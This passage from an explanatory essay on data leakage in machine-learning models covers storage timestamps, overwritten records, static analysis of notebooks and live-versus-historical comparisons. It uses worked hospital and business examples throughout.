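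A high score isn't good evidence of a leak either, because a legitimate measurement and a code entered after death can be equally important to a model. Agreement between methods doesn't distinguish the two, since a column that recorded the diagnosis could rank first by every method. In the ovarian cancer study, ph_ovar_sqx ranked first by Shapley values, by shuffling and by the model's built-in measure, and the researchers took this as a sign that the model had found real risk indicators.

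## Tracing where a value came from, and why statistics alone cannot decide

Either a leaking column or a real risk factor can rank first by every measure of importance. In their comment on the hypertension model, Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues make the stronger claim that no statistical method can identify leakage. They state that a leaking feature is a consequence of the outcome, and they assume without stating it that statistics cannot show which of two related things came first.

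The explicit premise is only roughly true, since a diagnostic model may use symptoms such as fever even though the disease causes them. The choice of features should depend on whether each value will be available and acceptable when the model runs, and the direction of cause is only a clue to that. The unstated premise is correct for a finished table that doesn't record when each value was entered, as a small example shows.

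### Two hospitals with identical tables

Suppose two hospitals want to predict which patients will develop an infection during their stay, and each has a single yes-or-no feature.

- At Northside, a nurse records on arrival whether the patient has had contact with a certain germ. Half have. Of these, 90% develop the infection, compared with 10% of the others.
- At Southside, half the patients develop the infection. After discharge, a clerk copies the outcome into a column and gets a random 10% of the entries wrong.

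| Feature | Infection | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 45% | 45% |
| yes | no | 5% | 5% |
| no | yes | 5% | 5% |
| no | no | 45% | 45% |

A statistical test is a calculation on such rows. Because the rows follow the same distribution at both hospitals, every possible result is equally likely at both. A test that flags the clerk's column 80% of the time also flags the nurse's column 80% of the time. More patients would give more precise estimates of the four percentages, which are the same anyway. In Bayes' rule,

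P(leak | table) / P(no leak | table) = P(leak) / P(no leak) × P(table | leak) / P(table | no leak)

the last fraction is 1, so the table leaves the odds of a leak where they were.

A model using either column is 90% accurate on held-out rows. The Northside model remains 90% accurate in use. The Southside column is still empty when the model runs, and if the software reads an empty field as "no", the model predicts that nobody has an infection and is right half the time.

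The example doesn't depend on these numbers, because any joint distribution can be written in both directions:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

The palliative-care code, for instance, has the same distribution as a sign that 3.65% of patients show on arrival, if 33% of patients with the sign die and 0.8% of those without it do. Adding more columns does not help by itself, since x can stand for a whole row of features. An analyst could choose between the two explanations by assuming that no legitimate feature predicts infection this well, but that assumption would come from knowledge of infections, not from the table.

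### What a screen can still do

Analysts often have such knowledge. In the Data Skeptic interview *Predictive Models on Random Data*, Claudia Perlich, who was on the team that won the breast cancer contest, says that an AUROC above 0.55 for predicting the stock market means something is wrong. She also describes a model at her advertising company that gave about 5% of people a more than 90% chance of clicking on an ad. She did not believe anyone could predict clicks with such certainty. In both cases, she could recognize the number as suspicious only because she already had an idea of what was possible.

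A screen also helps decide which features to investigate first. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, notes that models can have too many features for researchers to examine each one easily. If a table has 1,000 columns and someone has time to investigate 20, the 20 that the screen ranks highest are a sensible choice, although weak or rare leaks may rank lower.

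Elder Research's *It is a Mistake to Accept Leaks from the Future* describes a real auto club that wanted to know which members might buy insurance. The analysts found a code that appeared about a quarter of the time, always with people who had bought it. Nobody remembered what the code meant. After a long inquiry, they learned that it recorded the type of insurance cancellation, so only people who had already bought a policy could have the code. The statistical association drew attention to the code, but the analysts confirmed the leak by finding out what the code meant. One such search may not be enough, because removing the strongest leak can expose another. Elder Research reports that Dorian Pyle, who wrote a book on preparing data, has met problems that needed seven rounds.

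Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues are therefore right only if "pointing out" leakage means proving it from the finished table alone, rather than drawing attention to it. Proof requires information that the table usually lacks, such as when someone stored a value, which program produced it, or what it looks like in live use.

### The time a value was stored

A value in a database can have two times, the time it refers to and the time the system stored it. Suppose a patient arrives at 9:00 and the model runs at 10:00.

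| Value | Time it refers to | Time stored |
|---|---|---|
| Blood oxygen | 9:05 | 9:06 |
| Potassium in a blood sample | 9:10 | 10:40 |
| Cancer, flagged as present on admission | 9:00 | nine days later |

A filter on the middle column keeps all three values, but only the blood oxygen was on file at 10:00. Ramadan and colleagues therefore advise developers to rely on the storage time. In the time rule for student records described earlier, this means replacing the time of record r with its storage time, s(r):

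R_i(≤t) = { r in R_i : s(r) ≤ t }

The present-on-admission flag shows whether the patient had the condition on arrival, not whether anyone knew about it then, so it isn't the shortcut for billing codes that it seems to be. In the table, doctors might not have found the cancer until day 6. Staff also add the flag only after coding the stay, so it is available no earlier than the codes.

Such delays are common outside hospitals too. DSSG's *Top 10 ways your Machine Learning models may have leakage* lists data about past events that arrive late because collection is slow. Sometimes the recorded time is wrong for the purpose. *Preventing data leakage and handling time correctness*, a guide from the software company Kumo.ai, gives the example of a row dated to the start of a week that contains the number of items sold by the end of that week. The guide's remedy is to date the row to the end of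 the week.

The label's date also needs checking. C3 AI's *Common Prototyping Problem* describes a model for detecting electricity theft. An early version performed extremely well, but it relied on one work-order code among scores. Some investigators entered this code after a theft to mark a customer as a suspect, before the case reached the official fraud database. If an analyst takes the official entry as the date of the theft, the code appears to predate the theft, so even a filter that removes data stored after that date will keep it. C3 AI suggests ignoring data from a short period before the label, such as two or three days. This works only if the period is longer than the delay between the code and the official entry.

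Ramadan and colleagues also recommend fixing the prediction time in advance, asking clinicians and database staff what each time field means, and using the storage times to draw timelines of individual patients. They want papers to state briefly where each group of variables came from and when it was available. A reader of the hypertension study could have learned from such a statement, without opening the appendix, that the features included prescriptions. The statement would not have settled whether prescriptions should be among the features, since they were on file before the prediction was made.

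### Values that someone later overwrote

A storage time is useful only if the database also keeps the old value, and many databases do not. Elder Research points out that data warehouses, the large stores from which companies draw their reports, generally hold the best information to date about each customer. When something changes, the new value replaces the old one, often in a row that still has its original date.

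Rosset and colleagues ran into this problem when they predicted software purchases at IBM. Their other features used data only up to a fixed date, such as the end of 2006, but they had only the current versions of the companies' websites. A filter for companies known to IBM by the end of 2006 would have selected the right companies, but the text would still have come from their current websites.

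Suppose that 100 of 1,000 companies bought the product Websphere in 2007. At the end of 2006, 20 of these 100 already mentioned it on their websites, perhaps because they were considering buying it, and so did 36 of the other 900. By the time the team collected the text, another 40 buyers had added a mention of it.

| Text used | Buyers with the word | Others with the word | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
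| Websites at the end of 2006 | 20% | 4% | 0.58 |
| Websites when collected | 60% | 4% | 0.78 |

A salesperson would use the model on companies that have not bought the product yet, so 0.58 is the relevant figure. Deleting the word, as the team did with the obvious product names, removes legitimate evidence along with the leak. It also leaves other traces of the purchase, such as a job advertisement for someone to run the new software. Copies of the websites saved in 2006 would have solved both problems.

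Corrections to old figures have the same effect. A comment on the essay *Three Subtle Examples of Data Leakage* gives the example of revenue at Enron, the US energy company that collapsed after an accounting fraud. Putting the corrected revenue for 2000 into a historical table makes it look as if investors could have known it then. Storing both the reported and corrected figures, each with the date it became known, avoids this but needs a more complicated database.

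Summary tables lose the order of events. Perlich describes an attempt at Amazon to use customers' total spending in other categories to predict who would buy jewelry. Customers who had spent nothing in those categories were extremely likely to buy jewelry. The database contained only people who had bought something, so anyone with no other purchases must have bought jewelry. With a date on every purchase, the analyst could use everything a customer had bought up to today to predict jewelry purchases in the next month.

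### Separating learning from prediction

Kaufman and colleagues propose to avoid leakage with a particular way of managing data, followed by what they call a learn-predict separation. A team could put this into practice as follows:

1. When a value enters the database, the system attaches a tag with its source and storage time. A correction becomes a new entry with its own tag, and the old entry stays.
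2. The team chooses the label, the prediction time and the permitted sources before it sees any results.
3. For each row, a program collects only the values whose tags meet these conditions. The same program prepares the training rows, the test rows and the live cases.
4. The learning program receives the training features and labels. It uses only these rows to calculate averages and encodings and to choose columns.
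5. The prediction program receives the finished model and the test features, but no test labels. Someone compares its predictions with the labels afterwards.

The last two steps prevent errors such as target encoding before the split, but only the first three can exclude a leaking column. For the same reason, having an outsider run the test isn't enough. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) suggests that a client who pays for a model should keep the test data and evaluate the model on delivery. This stops the developers from adjusting the model to the test rows. But if the client takes those rows from a finished table, they contain the billing codes too.

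Tagging has to start when the data come in, because cleaning a table afterwards can leave traces. In the pneumonia contest, each record had room for four codes. According to mathbabe's *Columbia Data Science course, week 12* (2012), notes on a lecture by Perlich, the organizers replaced each pneumonia code with a blank marker and moved the remaining codes to the left. A record with only blank markers had therefore listed pneumonia and nothing else, while a record with four remaining codes had probably never listed it.

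Rosset and colleagues estimate that this clue alone gave an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.88 for their winning entry. They also reached 0.88 without deliberately including the clue, because their automatically built features captured it. A large gain from a small change to a model was a warning sign. A logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.80 when it treated the number of codes as a quantity, but 0.88 when it treated each number as a separate category, which let it single out records with no codes.

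### Following data through the code

If the analyst's own program created the leak, the evidence is in the code. Yang and colleagues built a static analysis tool, which examines Python notebooks (documents that mix code with its results) without running them. The tool follows each dataset from the line that loads it to the lines that train and test a model, and sorts the operations along the way by type. An operation that handles each row separately, such as replacing missing values with a fixed number, is harmless. An operation that combines rows, such as taking an average, can carry information from test rows to training rows. A third type makes new rows from old ones.

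The tool then looks for three patterns:

- Training and test data share rows, or rows made from the same originals.
- An operation that combines rows used the test data, and its result went into the training data.
- The notebook tests models repeatedly on the same data and has no untouched test set.

In one of their examples, a program selects 25 of 10,000 random features before splitting the data into training and test sets, and reports an accuracy of 0.76 where 0.5 would be correct. The tool finds the fault by tracing the training rows back to the selection step, which also used the rows that later became the test set.

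The researchers checked 100 notebooks by hand to measure the tool's accuracy. The tool could process 94 of them, and with three possible faults in each, this gave 282 yes-or-no decisions.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Faults found by hand | 59 |
| Faults the tool reported | 41 |
| Reports that were correct | 40 |
| Faults the tool missed | 19 |

The tool was right in 262 of the 282 decisions, or 92.9%. This figure overstates its ability a little, since a tool that never reported anything would be right in 79% of them. It is more informative that 98% of the tool's reports were correct and that it found 68% of the faults. The researcher who labelled the notebooks also made mistakes, and corrected the labels of seven notebooks after comparing them with the tool's output and consulting a colleague. When a calculation leaked test data, it was on average 293 lines away from where the training data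 were used.

Yang and colleagues ran the tool on 107,603 public notebooks and found at least one of the three patterns in 29.6% of them, and in 16.2% of the tutorials. The true share is probably higher, because the tool misses about a third of faults. But a notebook with a risky pattern does not necessarily have badly inflated scores. When the researchers corrected some notebooks, accuracy often barely changed. Roth likewise found that one common pattern, running a principal component analysis (which condenses many columns into a few) before the split, had a negligible effect. The average gain in AUROC was 0.08 times the standard deviation of the gains.

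The tool cannot detect most indirect label leakage, and Yang and colleagues explicitly exclude it because finding it requires understanding the data. A notebook that loads the finished hospital table, splits it immediately and makes no mistakes afterwards would pass, because the link between the palliative-care code and the outcome arose in the hospital, before the table existed, and does not appear in any line of the notebook.

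A data-flow tool can trace a column only through the code it analyzes. The column that Korkmaz added to the simulated patients came from a single line that averaged each patient's outcomes, and a tool for that programming language could in principle flag it. If a database had calculated the same average before exporting the table, the tool would have only a column of numbers to work with. Saving a table to a file and reloading it can also break the trail. Three of the 19 misses had a similar cause, because those notebooks saved a model to external storage or loaded one from it. Tracing a column back through the database queries that built the table is therefore worthwhile, even by hand.

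Some newer tools look for errors in time order. *A taxonomy for detecting and preventing temporal data leakage* (Mishra, Rangari and colleagues, 2026) studies the prediction of software builds, which turn source code into working programs. How long a build took, for example, is unknown until it ends, so using that duration in a prediction made earlier would be leakage. The paper provides open-source tools for finding such leakage in software prediction tasks.

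### Comparing history with live use

Rosset and colleagues recommend working in conditions close to real use early on, including a trial run in which the model makes live predictions. A trial run can distinguish Northside from Southside almost immediately, because Northside's column still has "yes" for half the new patients, while Southside's is empty.

This comparison needs no labels, so it can start before anyone knows how the new patients' stays will end. The palliative-care code appears for 3.65% of patients in the historical table. If it were really available one hour after admission, the chance of not seeing it once in n new patients would be

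(1 − 0.0365)ⁿ

which is 2.4% for 100 patients and 0.06% for 200. Comparing the model's live AUROC with its test score takes much longer. Only about 20 of 1,000 new patients will die, and the hospital has to wait for the others to be discharged.

A column can also change for reasons other than leakage, such as a new entry form or a winter with more flu patients. To rule out most of these, the hospital can save a copy of each patient's row when the model runs and compare it with the same patient's row after discharge. If the palliative-care code is absent from all 1,000 saved rows but present in 36 of the discharge rows, a change in the mix of patients cannot explain the difference.

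This statistical method does detect leakage, so the general claim that none can is false. It works because the saved rows contain information that the finished table lacks. It still cannot settle every case. The blood-pressure drugs would look the same in both copies, and whether to use them depends on the purpose of the prediction. C3 AI's work-order code might also appear in live data, for customers investigators already suspected.

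### One column, from alarm to decision

Suppose the hospital screens its 8,000 training stays, 160 of which ended in death, and a column called "care_plan_7" stands out. Its value is "yes" for 112 of the patients who died (70%) and 784 of the 7,840 survivors (10%), which gives an AUROC of 0.80. The doctors had expected no single measurement from the first hour to exceed 0.70.

The data dictionary describes the column only as "care plan reviewed". It could be a routine check of frail patients on arrival, or something nurses do when a patient gets worse. The analyst reads the query that builds the table and finds that it takes the latest version of each patient's form if the form is dated the day of admission. A ward nurse explains that staff reopen the form if a patient deteriorates, and that it keeps its original date. The date filter therefore doesn't exclude later changes.

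The record system has kept every version of the form along with the time it was stored, so the analyst can count how many entries were on file one hour after admission.

| "Yes" entries | Patients who died | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Stored within one hour | 48 | 588 |
| Stored later | 64 | 196 |
| Total | 112 | 784 |

More than half of the entries for patients who died came too late. The analyst rebuilds the column for the whole table, including the test rows, using only the versions stored within the hour. The new column is "yes" for 30% of the patients who died and 7.5% of the survivors, and its AUROC is 0.61.

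The rebuilt column still records a nurse's judgement, so the analyst asks who will use the prediction. The doctors who will use it want an estimate that takes the nurse's first assessment into account, so they agree to keep the column. If they had wanted a second opinion independent of the nurses, they would have dropped it.

The hospital then runs the model silently on 1,000 new patients. One hour after admission, 8.2% of them have a "yes", compared with the 8.0% expected from the rebuilt column and the 11.2% expected from the original, so the correction seems to have worked. The analyst removes the original column, retrains the model and adds an entry to the variable statement: "care_plan_7: nursing form, versions stored within one hour of admission; later versions excluded because staff update the form when patients deteriorate."

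Without the stored versions, the analyst could not have recovered the early entries. The hospital would have had to leave the column out, or save a copy of the form at the one-hour mark for every new patient until it had enough copies to train a model.
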